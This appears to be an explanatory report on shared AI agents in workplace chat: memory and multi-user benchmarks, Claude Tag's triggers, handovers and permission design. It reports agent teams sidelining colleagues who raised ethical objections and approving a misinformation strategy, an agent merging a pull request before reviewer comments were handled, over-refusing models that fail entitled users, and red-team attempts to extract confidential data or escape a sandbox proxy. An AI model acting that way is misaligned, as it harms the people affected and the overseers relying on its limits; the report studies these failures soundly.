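Guo and colleagues reached 63% with GPT-5.5, nearly 9 points above the best rival they tested. Their system stores messages unchanged. When asked a question, it looks for bursts of relevant discussion and identifies which messages revised earlier ones. The three papers used different models to grade answers, so small differences between their scores mean little.

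Agents still struggle with questions about information that has changed. Lu and colleagues raised the score on these to only 47%, but the same system answered 97% of the update questions correctly in EverMemBench, another group-chat benchmark. The difficulty evidently depends a lot on how researchers choose the questions, so a firm can't treat either figure as the chance that its own agent will get a changed refund limit right.

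None of these papers ran GroupMemBench on the strongest models from autumn 2026, such as Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested those models on a different set of 140 tasks. For that study, people and coding agents carried out research projects together in a Slack workspace, producing 15 channels and about 3,000 messages, linked to code repositories and documents. People wrote about a third of the messages and substantially rewrote another third. The tested agents kept no notes and searched the workspace for each question.

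Gemini 4 Argon scored 80%, Claude Fable 5.1 74% and GPT-6 Astra 60%. Three researchers who could use AI tools averaged 84.5% (margin of error about ±7 points), so the best agent came close. Most of the 33 combinations of model and software scored below 66%.

The example firm would recognize the agents' mistakes. Asked when two people last met, an agent would find a meeting in one channel, check the messages around it and miss a later meeting in another channel. Agents also treated plans as finished work, describing a section of a paper as if it existed when someone had only proposed it. The GPT models had particular trouble with questions that assumed something false. On a quarter of the unanswerable questions, GPT-6 Astra gave a specific answer and noted only at the end that it rested on a different premise, which would mislead someone who read only the first line of a Slack reply.

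### One agent, several people giving instructions

A shared agent also has to decide whose requests to carry out and what to tell each person. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), from Stanford, MIT and other universities, argue that models are poorly prepared for this because their training conversations usually have a single user. The chat interfaces they tested also had no separate role for each person, so they had to put everyone's messages, labelled by name, into one user's turn. Their benchmark, MUSES-Bench, has four tasks.

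In the first task, the agent chooses which instructions to accept when people of different rank disagree. For instance, a chief executive orders a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it and blog about it. The F1 score is twice the number of instructions the agent rightly accepts, divided by the number it accepts plus the number it should have accepted. If it should accept four instructions and accepts five, three of them correctly, it gets 6/9, or 67%. The score penalises both obeying the wrong people and ignoring the right ones. The second task checks whether the agent carries out instructions, including simple requirements such as a word limit.

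The third task puts the agent in charge of confidential information, such as a salary database that an HR director may use but an engineer may not. Some people try to get it by falsely claiming to have permission, applying pressure or pretending to be someone else. The privacy score measures how reliably the agent keeps information from people who shouldn't have it, and the utility score measures how reliably it helps those who should. An agent that refused everybody would get 100% for privacy and 0% for utility. In the fourth task, the agent arranges a meeting among people who might not say when they're free until asked.

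Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models. These are five of the results, in percent:

| Model | Privacy | Utility | Meetings arranged |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked anything but often failed people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite. GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, did fairly well on both. Privacy can also decline during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. A short trial in which the agent refuses one improper request is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a channel where people can keep asking.

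The team also tested whether the difficulty came from having several users. In one control, a single organiser held everyone's calendar and spoke for them all. The success rate rose by 15 to 32 points for each of four models, so much of the trouble lay in keeping track of separate people rather than in finding a free hour. In another test, the instructions gave authority to whoever owned the task, often a junior employee. Three models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 7 points, apparently because it partly deferred to job titles. At the example firm, that might mean favouring a director over the analyst who runs the month's accounts.

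### Breaking a request into steps

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORG-AGENT*, tried to improve results on both benchmarks with one system. Org-Agent splits a request into small steps and works out which ones need the results of others. Suppose a support employee asks, "Can I tell the clinic its export will be ready on the date we agreed?" The agent has to:

1. find out which export project the employee means;
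2. find the agreed date in that project's messages;
3. check whether anyone later moved the date;
4. decide whether the employee may share it;
5. reply.

Org-Agent stores the steps as a graph, with an arrow from each step to any step that depends on it. It rejects loops, in which two steps would wait for each other, and orders the steps so that each comes after those it needs. If a new message changes the request, Org-Agent revises the remaining steps. To carry them out, the model can search by similarity, filter messages by author, role or channel, and follow links from a message to its replies and later decisions. Org-Agent passes each result to the next step through a running memory.

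With every system using GPT-4o-mini, Org-Agent scored 44% on GroupMemBench, compared with 39% for Hindsight and 38% for keyword search. On updates, Org-Agent scored 29%, compared with 16% for keyword search. It did worse than Hindsight on term ambiguity and worse than keyword search on abstention.

When Zhuang and colleagues added Org-Agent to three models, each model's average score on MUSES-Bench rose, but some of the scores within those averages fell sharply.

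| Model | Average without Org-Agent | Average with Org-Agent | Change in privacy | Change in utility |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1 | 72.4 | +0.7 | −8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.8 | 85.0 | +4.0 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5 | 68.8 | −16.8 | +7.0 |

With Org-Agent, GPT-4o-mini gained 23 points and Qwen3-32B gained 16 at organising meetings, but Qwen3-32B protected information from fewer than half of the people who shouldn't have seen it. A firm would be unlikely to accept that in return for better-organised meetings.

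The team removed one part of Org-Agent at a time and reran the tests, and the results suggest that the tools mattered more than the ordering of steps. Without the dependencies between steps, Org-Agent's score fell from 44.0% to 41.6% on GroupMemBench, about 18 of 745 questions, and from 72.4% to 71.1% on MUSES-Bench. Without the filters, links and running memory, it fell to 40.4% and 67.1%. These tests used only GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model may need less help with planning. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, plain keyword search with GPT-5.6-luna scored 46% on GroupMemBench, slightly more than Org-Agent with the older model, though with a different grader.

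### What the tests leave out

None of these benchmarks uses months of real traffic from a company's channels. Privacy is an obvious obstacle, and *GroupChat-Bench* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoided it by using television scripts in place of group chats. The GroupMemBench team had a month of its own real chat logs, but used them only to judge how realistic the invented messages looked. Real channels have screenshots, voice notes, jokes and long silences, and people often finish a discussion in person. A benchmark built from complete written records can't measure how an agent copes when part of the discussion is missing.

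The tests also consist mostly of questions with one correct answer. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) points out that an assistant can find the right memory and still use it badly when a request has no fixed answer, such as planning a team's week around everyone's constraints. *EGCForest* (2026), which presents a memory for company group chats, leaves task coordination and long-term planning to future work.

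Chat is only one part of a firm's records. *Mem++* (2026) reports results on OrgMemBench, a benchmark for records that many people write separately in emails, tickets, meeting notes and shared documents. Some of its questions are about the chain of reasons behind a decision, like the analyst's question about the 30-day grace period. Memory systems designed for conversations did much worse on this benchmark. Mem++ did better by keeping the records intact and selecting what is relevant only when someone asks a question.

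The closest thing to a study of real company records is SAP's *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), which describes a memory that coding agents share across selected teams at the company. With the developer's approval, an agent submits something it learned during a task, and a curation system turns it into question-and-answer entries. By 22 July 2026 the system had processed 900 submissions. Of these, 483 produced 1,144 entries and 417 produced none, apparently mostly because they repeated what the memory already held. SAP was still evaluating whether agents find the relevant entries, whether the entries help with later work and whether they stay current. These numbers therefore show that a firm can fill such a memory, but not that the answers are right.

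A firm can test its own agent in an afternoon. The example firm could list ten decisions that changed in the past year and have different employees ask about each one in #billing and #support. It should add a few questions about things nobody decided, and a few that the agent shouldn't answer for the person asking. The finance head and the support lead could then mark the answers.

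## How an agent decides to act and carries work from tool to tool

Group chat benchmarks mostly end with an answer. A workplace agent also acts on what it finds, and it can use a firm's chat, ticket tracker and code to handle one request before anything reaches a customer.

### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose the clocks go back on a Sunday, and on Monday a clinic tells the example firm that its appointment reminders showed the wrong hour. At 10:02 a support employee posts the complaint in #support and mentions the agent. She names the repository that holds the reminder code and asks for a ticket, a fix and a draft reply to the clinic. If the agent is Claude Tag, the work goes roughly as follows, according to Anthropic's documentation from July to October 2026.

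The mention starts a session in its own sandbox, a temporary cloud computer where Claude runs code. The sandbox starts without the firm's code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag for Claude Code users*, Claude copies in a repository when the message names one that an administrator has opened to the channel, then loads any instructions the programmers keep there. If an employee writes only "reminders are broken again" and doesn't name a repository, Claude may give a diagnosis without having opened the code.

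Claude reads the thread and the channel's history. It looks in the ticket tracker for an existing report, files a new ticket, reproduces the wrong hour in the sandbox, corrects the code and runs the tests. It can use only the tools that an administrator has connected to #support, and an automatic checker can stop any action. The thread keeps the connections it started with. If an administrator connects the ticket tracker at 10:10, after the thread has started, Claude still can't file the ticket from it, and somebody has to start a new thread.

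Meanwhile, Claude ticks off the items on a checklist by editing one message. Slack doesn't notify anyone about edits, so an agent that is working can look stuck. At 10:20 the support lead replies that the clinic has a branch in another time zone, and Claude adds this to the job without being mentioned again.

At 10:40 Claude posts the ticket, a draft reply and a draft pull request (a proposed code change that a programmer can review and merge). If someone replies on Wednesday, Anthropic builds a new sandbox and the session continues from the conversation. Claude would have to recreate any file that existed only in the old sandbox.

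The clinic has still heard nothing. The reply shouldn't say the problem is fixed until the new code is live, and Claude can't know when that happens unless it can see the firm's release system or somebody tells it. Anthropic's *Good habits for working with Claude Tag* recommends giving every task an end that Claude can observe. Claude can close a task itself if it ends when the tests pass. A task to draft a reply ends when one person approves the draft. "Look into the reminders" has no defined end, so nobody can tell when to close it.

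Vague conditions can also cause mistakes. Anthropic warns that Claude, if asked to "babysit" a pull request until it merges, may merge it as soon as the approvals arrive, before anyone has dealt with the reviewers' comments. The support employee would do better to require approvals, resolved comments and the programmer's final go-ahead before the merge, and to send the reply herself once the fix is live.

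Claude can also follow up, such as by posting when a review of the pull request comes in or checking after three days whether the fix held. In Anthropic's example of a stalled design review, Claude nudges the reviewers after two weekdays without a reply. Under the sample instruction, a comment doesn't count as approval.

### What starts work

| Trigger | In the example firm | What the agent has to judge |
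| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A mention | An employee tags the agent about the reminders | How to do the task |
| A reply in a thread it has joined | The support lead adds the second time zone | Whether the reply changes the task or is a remark between colleagues |
| A schedule | Every weekday at 9, list complaints nobody has answered | What belongs on the list |
| An event | A reviewer comments on the pull request | Whether anyone needs to know |
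| Its own judgement | Two people describe the same fault and mention nobody | Whether to do anything |

Scheduled and event-driven work are both routines. According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, an employee sets one up with a single message in a channel, and it then runs with the same connections as a request typed there. For instance, Claude might watch three announcement channels and post once a day if anything affects customer training.

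A channel can also give Claude a standing role. In #support, Claude might look for duplicates of each request that tags it, answer the request if an answer exists, and otherwise pass it to the right person. Anthropic suggests adding a Friday summary that covers posts that didn't tag Claude, because people forget to tag it.

The last row of the table is the hardest to get right, and for a while Anthropic's own guidance on it was inconsistent. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* said that Claude responds in a channel when tagged and doesn't act on its own unless users have told it to. Anthropic's reference documentation from the same month said that Claude sometimes answers untagged messages when it judges that a reply is warranted, and *Control when Claude Tag responds* kept that description in July. A firm that had read only the first guide might not have expected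 Claude to answer a question meant for the support lead.

Editing an old message to add a mention doesn't trigger a response from Claude. Anthropic says that if an administrator has excluded an employee from using Claude, that employee's messages never prompt an automatic reply, even in a channel where Claude answers everyone else.

### From single messages to the whole channel

Until August 2026, a classifier (a small model that sorts its input into categories) decided when Claude should act without being mentioned. It made a separate yes-or-no decision for each new message.

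Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), published on 13 August, shows why judging each message separately failed, using the example of two engineers chasing the same bug. Priya posted a theory about the cause, and Devon posted evidence that bore on it. Neither had time to investigate, and neither asked for help. The classifier did nothing both times. That was correct for each message on its own, but together the messages described a job that Claude could start.

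Anthropic removed the classifier. Claude now considers messages from across the channel, its memory and any standing instructions, and makes one of four moves:

- **Reply in the channel**, if the answer is short, can be checked and is new to the people there.
- **Start deeper work in a thread**, if a message deserves real time.
- **Pass the message to work already under way**, if it adds to something Claude is doing.
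- **Say nothing.**

In the bug example, Claude chooses the second move. It opens a thread, starts investigating and brings in both engineers. If Devon later posts an update elsewhere in the channel, Claude can pass it to that thread.

The third move addresses a weakness of the older design. Sessions in different threads don't share state directly, so someone had to relay information between them. Claude's general presence in the channel can now do this.

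Anthropic grades these choices against a rubric that includes how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person is better suited to respond. To judge the last of these, Claude has to know who knows what. At the example firm, Claude should leave a question about an angry clinic to the support lead, but she may never have written down that she handles such questions.

Anthropic says the change made Claude "roughly 30% better" at determining when to respond unprompted and when not to. It hasn't published the test set, the starting score or the measure, so the figure is hard to interpret. If #support gets 200 messages a day and 10 of them deserve a reply from the agent, an agent that never spoke would be right 95% of the time. Accuracy can rise by 30% only if it starts below 77%, because 1.3 times 77 is about 100. So if the 30% is a rise in accuracy, the old classifier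 did worse than an agent that never spoke would in a channel like this one.

More likely, Anthropic measured something else, perhaps performance on a set of difficult cases, the drop in mistakes, or rubric scores. A drop in mistakes from 10% to 7%, for example, would be a 30% improvement. It is also unclear whether Claude now interrupts less often, misses fewer chances to help, or both.

How much each of those two mistakes matters depends on the channel. Anthropic's June guide suggests that people might want Claude to answer everything in a busy feedback channel, because they will correct a wrong answer, while a missed question will stay unanswered. This holds only if someone who can spot the mistake reads the answer. In #billing, where the analyst asked about the 30-day grace period, nobody may know that an answer is wrong.

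Slackbot leaves more of the decision to the user. In its October 2026 release, Slack introduced event-triggered tasks, which Slackbot can start when, for example, a sales deal reaches a new stage. The user decides in advance which event matters and how much to delegate, from "ask me first" to "always for this task". By contrast, when Claude Tag works unprompted, the model decides whether something matters and how to respond, within limits the firm has set.

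Slackbot's approach is easier to predict, but it wouldn't have helped Priya and Devon, since nobody would have set up a task for two remarks that happened to fit together. A firm could reasonably use both, with explicit settings for anything that reaches a customer and the model's judgement for internal investigations.

### When one agent hands work to another

In Slack, one agent can give another a job by tagging it, as a person would. In Slack's example, a triage agent that sorts incoming problems tags Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition. Devin prepares a fix and the tech lead approves it in the thread. Slack argues that this makes handovers easy to inspect because colleagues can read them.

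The receiving agent still gets only a message and has to reconstruct the rest. When someone tags Claude partway through a thread, it doesn't get other bots' replies, so it wouldn't see a triage agent's diagnosis of the reminder fault. The employee who tagged Claude would have to repeat the diagnosis or link to it.

Conditions can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. Say the support lead writes that nobody should text the clinic's patients again until the clinic agrees. The triage agent then asks a coding agent to "correct the time zone and resend failed reminders", without mentioning that condition. The coding agent follows the request, and 300 patients get another text.

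Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and two research programmes, found this kind of loss among cooperating agents. Their paper, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared a single agent with a team built from the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025.

The agents received 12 tasks in which the business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. Ten were consulting assignments based on US enforcement actions. In one, the agents advised a regional bank on how to grow its profits, a goal the lender Countrywide had achieved through discriminatory lending. The consulting teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager split the work into tickets and coding agents approved each other's changes. One involved a news recommender that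 gained views by promoting misinformation, and the other a hospital system that saved money by leaving patients untreated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

For the consulting tasks, a language model graded each proposal for business value and for ethics, meaning how well it followed Claude's published principles. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics, on a scale of 1 to 7. They refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal scored 74 of them and also rated single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams on a scale of 0 to 1. This gap was smaller than the model grader's, and the raters were crowdworkers, not experts in ethics or law.

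The researchers traced the gap to how teams divided and reviewed work. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. Some agents then stopped emailing the colleagues who had objected. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a strategy that maximised misinformation even though it had written a more balanced one itself. Reviewers often ran only the existing tests before approving a ticket. The same could easily happen with the clinic's reminders.

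The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. The table shows how far teams differed from single agents, in points out of 100, with Opus 4.1 and the later Opus 4.5.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Consulting | −48.3 | −4.5 | +55.0 | +6.2 |
| News recommender | −14.2 | −14.2 | +8.7 | +9.8 |
| Sepsis treatment | −15.4 | −0.7 | +16.3 | +1.3 |

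With the later model, the gap almost closed on two tasks and didn't change on the third. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, as Opus 4.1 did. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the team's procedures. Team structure made little difference across 90 randomly varied consulting teams.

The experiment gives little evidence of how often a workplace agent would do something unethical, because the researchers chose tasks where doing so paid off. The teams also had no people in them, whereas in a Slack thread the support lead might notice the resent texts in time. The more useful finding for a firm is that a condition can get lost when a job is split, because everyone assumes somebody else is keeping to it. A firm can reduce that risk by repeating the conditions in each handover message and by giving the person who approves the result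 the original request as well as the code.

### What firms use shared agents for

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu confirmed that Anthropic's 65% figure counts only the product engineering team's pull requests, not the whole company's.

A one-line correction and a new feature each count as one pull request. Wu also said that Claude Code remains the best place for the most complex tasks, while Claude Tag suits work such as fixing reported bugs without being prompted. In one example Wu gave, Claude Tag watches a channel for bug reports, proposes a fix for each and tags the engineer who last changed that part of the code. The 65% may therefore include many small fixes. It doesn't measure how much time the team saved or how many of the fixes would have happened anyway.

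The team could absorb so many pull requests partly because people don't read all of them. Owners still review changes to the core of each product by hand, but an automated reviewer increasingly handles changes to the outer parts alone. Wu said the team took more than six months to reach that point. The team added each change that had caused an incident to the reviewer's tests. If a firm of 200 copied the agent without the reviewer, its programmers would probably spend much of their time reviewing pull requests.

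Outside engineering, Todorova (2026), in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, describes three colleagues' work:

- Hema Thanki in product marketing turned a thread of more than 15 messages into a customer document in 45 minutes. Claude wrote the first draft in about two minutes. The rest went on checking facts, adding sources and correcting the emphasis, which was off because Claude had seen only part of the thread.
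- Steph Soderborg in product operations got a list of about 24 customer accounts that had asked for a new feature, in about 26 minutes. Claude merged its results with a list from another internal assistant and removed the duplicates.
- Molly Villagra, a lawyer, set up a channel where Claude checks marketing material before the legal team does. Reviews that had taken a day or longer now take 30 minutes.

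Soderborg also asked Claude for every product problem that large customers had reported in the past week. After about 50 minutes, it posted 37 issues. When she asked it to check its work, it found 15 more. If all 15 belonged on the list, the first version had missed 29% of the issues, and she might not have known without asking.

These are Anthropic's examples of its own product, and it notes that the times reflect individual experiences and will vary. They also mix turnaround time with working time. A legal review that comes back in 30 minutes is faster, which matters before a launch, but it may save the lawyer only a few minutes of work. Cognition, which sells Devin, reports that its engineers ship 50% more pull requests a week with it. That count also leaves out the time people spend reviewing.

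### Time saved and time spent

Better evidence would compare similar work with and without a shared agent, and include the time people spend briefing and checking it. Anthropic's best-known study of its own staff, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), doesn't provide that evidence. It drew on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and usage data, but it studied Claude Code and was carried out in August 2025, ten months before Claude Tag's launch.

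Figures from outside the vendors show some of the time staff spend checking and correcting AI output, though mostly for AI in general rather than agents. Hale (2026) reported in *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'* that staff spend hours each week checking AI's work. A Stanford Social Media Lab survey, which Heute's *Chefin* reported in November 2026, found that about 38% of office workers regularly receive careless AI-written messages and documents, and that these workers spend three to four hours a month correcting them. An agent that drafts the clinic's reply could add to that work or reduce it, depending on whether it has the facts.

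The average Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to O'Connor's *هل نريد حقاً أن تقف الآلات وراء ظهورنا في العمل؟*, the Arabic edition of a November 2026 *Financial Times* column. The company may simply have grown, or its staff may have more to decide now that building takes less time, so we can't conclude from this figure that agents cause meetings. But it is some evidence against the idea that a firm full of agents needs less coordination between people.

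Anthropic acknowledges that the main limit is human review. An employee can start any number of threads but has to review the results one at a time. If each takes six minutes to check, 20 threads take two hours. Anthropic recommends reviewing threads in batches, keeping one channel per project, and asking Claude to attach proof, such as test results, so that people can check that instead of the transcript.

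The example firm could measure this by spending two months assigning every other suitable bug report to the agent and the rest to people alone. It would then compare how long each clinic waited for a correct reply, how many minutes staff spent, and how often the fault came back. Each of these would be more informative than the number of pull requests.

### Noise, duplicates and forgotten routines

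An agent's most visible failure is talking too much. Anyone in a channel can tell Claude to answer only when mentioned, and since August any member can also switch off automatic responses there. In July, that instruction didn't cover threads Claude had already joined, so people had to quiet Claude in each one.

Claude also goes to sleep in a channel where it repeatedly concludes that it has nothing to add, and wakes when someone mentions it. This cuts noise, but it makes Claude's silence ambiguous. After a slow week in #support, Claude may not respond to the first report of a serious fault because it has stopped following closely, and staff could think it saw no problem. Staff who need an answer should tag it.

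Duplicate work usually starts when two people report the same thing. If a second support employee tags Claude about reminders in a new thread, that starts a second session with its own sandbox and copy of the code. Anthropic says that since August, Claude can notice when two investigations concern the same bug. Checking the ticket tracker first also helps if the first session has already filed its ticket.

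Conflicting instructions are harder to handle. In one thread the support lead tells Claude to show reminder times in the clinic's time zone, and in another a programmer tells it to use the patient's. Each session follows its instructions and produces a pull request that passes its own tests. Even if Claude recognises that both threads concern the same fault, that doesn't settle which person is right, and Anthropic treats a reply from anyone in the channel as direction.

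Someone therefore has to make the decision and record it where it will apply to every new thread. In Claude Tag, the channel's written instructions are the better place because they outrank its notes. Changes to the instructions apply only to new sessions, so anyone who settles the time zone question should also post the answer in threads that are already open.

Routines fail more slowly, because an old instruction can keep producing neat, plausible posts long after it stopped being right. Anthropic ran into this problem with its data agent, which answers questions about business figures in Slack using files that define each measure. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* warns that an agent working from last week's definitions will confidently give an outdated, wrong answer. Someone reading a single number in a chat message doesn't see the surrounding charts that might have raised a doubt.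 Anthropic therefore has the agent reread the current files for every conversation.

Outdated records can also send work to the wrong person. O'Connor describes an Anthropic employee who was named in a months-old document about company merchandise. Agents kept sending this employee requests for T-shirts and mugs, even though their job had since changed.

Suppose that after the reminder fault, the example firm's programmer sets up a daily check for complaints about wrong times and tells Claude to skip days with nothing to report. By spring everyone has forgotten it. Under Anthropic's rules as of July 2026, the check keeps running if the programmer leaves the firm, even if it is no longer useful. It stops if someone removes the programmer from the channel, so tidying the member list could end a check the firm still needs. Because the check posts only when it finds complaints, silence could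 mean either that there were none or that the check had stopped.

Anyone in the channel can ask Claude to list its routines and can change or stop them. According to Anthropic, a channel settings page also shows each routine's schedule, status and last run. A recent run shows that a routine still works, but not that anyone reads its posts. The simplest safeguard is to include an end date and the name of a responsible person in the original request, so that the daily check stops in spring unless that person renews it.

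## Whose permissions the agent uses

The example firm's daily check on reminder times runs with the channel's access rather than the login of the programmer who set it up, so it can keep running after that programmer leaves. Most older office software instead gives each person whatever access their own account allows.

### Acting as the person who asks

Suppose a firm keeps its business figures in a data warehouse, a database that collects copies of records from other systems for analysis, and lets only six employees query it. An agent that acts as the user logs in to the warehouse with the account of whoever asked, so it can retrieve a figure for one of the six but not for a trainee who asks the same question. The firm doesn't need new rules, because the warehouse enforces the existing ones.

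Anthropic's ordinary connectors, which employees use with its private assistants, are limited to each employee's own permissions. If someone can't edit a document themselves, Claude can't edit it for them. An administrator can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked", but Anthropic says these settings can only narrow a person's rights.

The arrangement can also work in a shared channel, as long as each request has one sender. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), a review by a security company, gives Slack's GitHub integration as an example. Each employee links a GitHub account, and a command they type in a channel reaches only what they are allowed to see.

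In June 2026, Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gave two reasons for no longer having agents use the asker's permissions in channels. Agents increasingly work on a schedule or in response to an event, so there may be no asker whose account they could use. Several people may also steer a task at once, and then no one person's permissions are right every time.

The reminder fault shows the second difficulty, because the support lead added to a job that a support employee had started. If the agent kept using the employee's account, the lead would be directing work through the employee's login. If it switched to the lead's account, everything it had read as the employee would still be in the conversation. If it used only what both accounts could access, it might lose tools each time someone joined in.

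### How agent identity works in Claude Tag

Claude Tag avoids the choice by giving Claude its own accounts. The rules below are Anthropic's as of early December 2026. The product is still in beta, and some of the rules have changed since the summer.

An administrator first creates a service account for Claude in each tool, then decides where Claude may use each account. Access can apply to all of Slack, to one workspace or to one channel. The administrator can also group connectors, repositories and instructions into a bundle and attach it at any of those levels.

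Anthropic's June post described a workspace baseline that administrators could override in particular channels, though channel settings mostly add to the baseline rather than replace it. According to Anthropic, a repository granted to the whole workspace remains available in every channel there, whatever an administrator adds to the channel. Removing a bundle from #support takes away only what that bundle added there. When Claude holds two logins for the same service, however, it uses the one from the narrowest level and doesn't try the wider one if the narrow one fails. The firm could therefore give most channels a read-only warehouse login and give the data team's private channel one that can also write.

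Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and a single identity across a workspace's public channels. Claude in #legal can't read code unless an administrator granted it access there, and #legal's access to contracts doesn't extend to engineering channels.

An administrator could easily give more channels access to a service than intended. According to Anthropic, the first login added for a service on Claude's general connectors page works in every channel as soon as it is saved. If the example firm added its accounting system there for #billing, #support would have access too. Starting from the #billing page avoids this. A second login for the same service is off everywhere until the administrator chooses where it applies.

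Connectors also can't be limited to particular folders or projects. Claude can reach whatever its account in the tool can reach, so the firm has to limit the account itself, for example by sharing only two folders with it. An administrator can allow a login to read but not delete, or restrict it to certain addresses within a service. These restrictions limit the operations Claude can request but don't filter the records it gets back. Anthropic advises against connecting a personal login, since everyone in the channel could then use it through Claude.

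Now suppose the analyst asks Claude in #billing how many clinics had a failed payment last month, and the channel has the warehouse. The request goes through these steps:

1. Claude works in the thread's sandbox, which holds no passwords or keys for the connected tools.
2. Claude writes a query and sends it from the sandbox towards the warehouse.
3. Agent Proxy, a checkpoint between the sandbox and everything outside it, compares the destination with the channel's rules.
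4. If the rules match the destination to one of the channel's logins, the proxy takes that login from a separate store and attaches it to the request. If they allow the destination without a login, the request goes through bare. If no rule covers the destination, the proxy blocks the request.
5. The warehouse answers, and Claude posts the result in the thread.

When the proxy blocks a destination, Claude names it in the thread so an administrator can add it. The security firm Pluto Security tried to reach unlisted destinations through commands in the sandbox and through Claude's tool for opening web pages, and the proxy blocked both routes.

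This design protects the keys well because neither the model nor the sandbox ever has one to reveal. But someone can still use a key without seeing it, for example by getting Claude to run a query and return the result.

The proxy also doesn't cover web searches, which run on Anthropic's servers, so Claude can quote a page it found in a search and then report that it can't open the link. Requests to GitHub go through a separate proxy that limits them to the repositories granted to the channel, although Anthropic says Claude may still be able to copy public ones. New set-ups can reach a list of common software download sites before an administrator configures anything.

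If the analyst messages Claude privately instead, the session runs on the analyst's own Claude account, with the analyst's connectors and permissions. In July, pull requests opened under the user's name, but by December they came from Claude's own GitHub account, even when the request was private. In a group message, Claude has the workspace's access, as it does in a channel with no added access of its own.

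Employees who haven't connected a Claude account are a further exception. For a limited time they can message Claude at the firm's expense. Anthropic says these sessions run under Claude's identity, with the access that a new channel created by that employee would have. These employees can therefore privately use any access the firm grants across the whole workspace.

### Personal connectors come into channels

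In June, Anthropic argued that a shared channel could never give people access to someone's private documents, because it involved no personal logins. The July version of Anthropic's *How agent identity works* limited personal connectors to direct messages. By 10 September, its *Personal connectors in channels* described them as available in the channels of a limited number of organisations. Anthropic announced the feature on 24 September, according to the reference page *Claude Tag*, and by December it was on for every firm on the Team plan.

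According to Anthropic, when an analyst asks Claude in #billing to compare the month's failed payments with a spreadsheet in the analyst's own Google Drive, Claude shows a prompt that only the analyst can see. "Allow" lets Claude use the connector and post results, holding back anything that looks sensitive. "Allow with review" holds every result until the analyst approves it. "Don't allow" declines. If the analyst allows it, with or without review, Claude reads the payment records with the channel's login and the spreadsheet with the analyst's.

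Nobody else can use the analyst's connector. If the support lead replies in the thread "also list what's in the salaries folder", Claude should treat that as information about the task and not as an instruction. If she makes her own request, Claude handles it with the channel's access or offers to use her connectors. Routines never use personal connectors.

The side-door argument therefore no longer holds in its original form. The analyst's private spreadsheet can now end up in #billing, though only if the analyst lets Claude open it. A check looks for sensitive content such as passwords, pay, health information and unannounced plans, but Anthropic calls it "a screen, not a guarantee". The check also doesn't compare the analyst's access with that of other people in the channel.

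Administrators can't switch the feature off for the whole firm. They can remove a particular connector, which also removes it from employees' private work. On the Enterprise plan, they can require employees to review every result before Claude posts it. The Team plan, which a firm of 200 might well choose, doesn't have this setting.

### OpenAI's shared connections

OpenAI lets the builder of an agent choose between two kinds of account for each app. With an end-user account, each person logs in as themselves, while an agent-owned account gives everyone who runs the agent one shared connection.

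In April 2026, OpenAI explained that agents in Slack generally rely on shared connections because Slack can't pause a run to have each person log in. By November, according to OpenAI, every app that an agent used in Slack had to have a shared connection. Claude Tag's personal connectors suggest that this is partly a design choice. Claude does stop in a Slack thread to get one person's permission, which it can do because that person has already linked their accounts.

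A shared connection is riskier when the builder sets it up with a personal account. If the finance head builds an agent for the month-end close, connects it to the accounting system with her own login and adds it to the #support channel, everyone in the channel can use her access through the agent. OpenAI warns about this, recommends using service accounts instead and lets administrators decide which roles may publish agents with shared connections.

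By default, an agent needs a person's approval each time before it writes to a connected app, for example to send an email or edit a record. This makes particular sense in Slack, where the agent uses the same login whoever is asking, so the connected app can't check whether that person could have done the same thing directly. Requiring approval means a person still checks the action. The builder can change the setting to "Never ask" or choose different settings for particular actions.

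The default applies only to writing, so it does little to stop an agent from telling people things they shouldn't know. OpenAI has a separate control, called action constraints, that limits what the agent can request from an app. For example, a builder could let the agent send email only to addresses at the firm, or read only one named document. The constraints don't filter what the app returns, so an agent barred from searching for the word "confidential" can still receive an email containing it if another permitted search finds that email.

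### Which answers are safe to post

To compare these arrangements, let B be everything an administrator has granted the agent in a channel, and P everything the person asking may reach with their own accounts.

- An agent with its own identity can reach **B**.
- An agent acting as the user can reach **P**.
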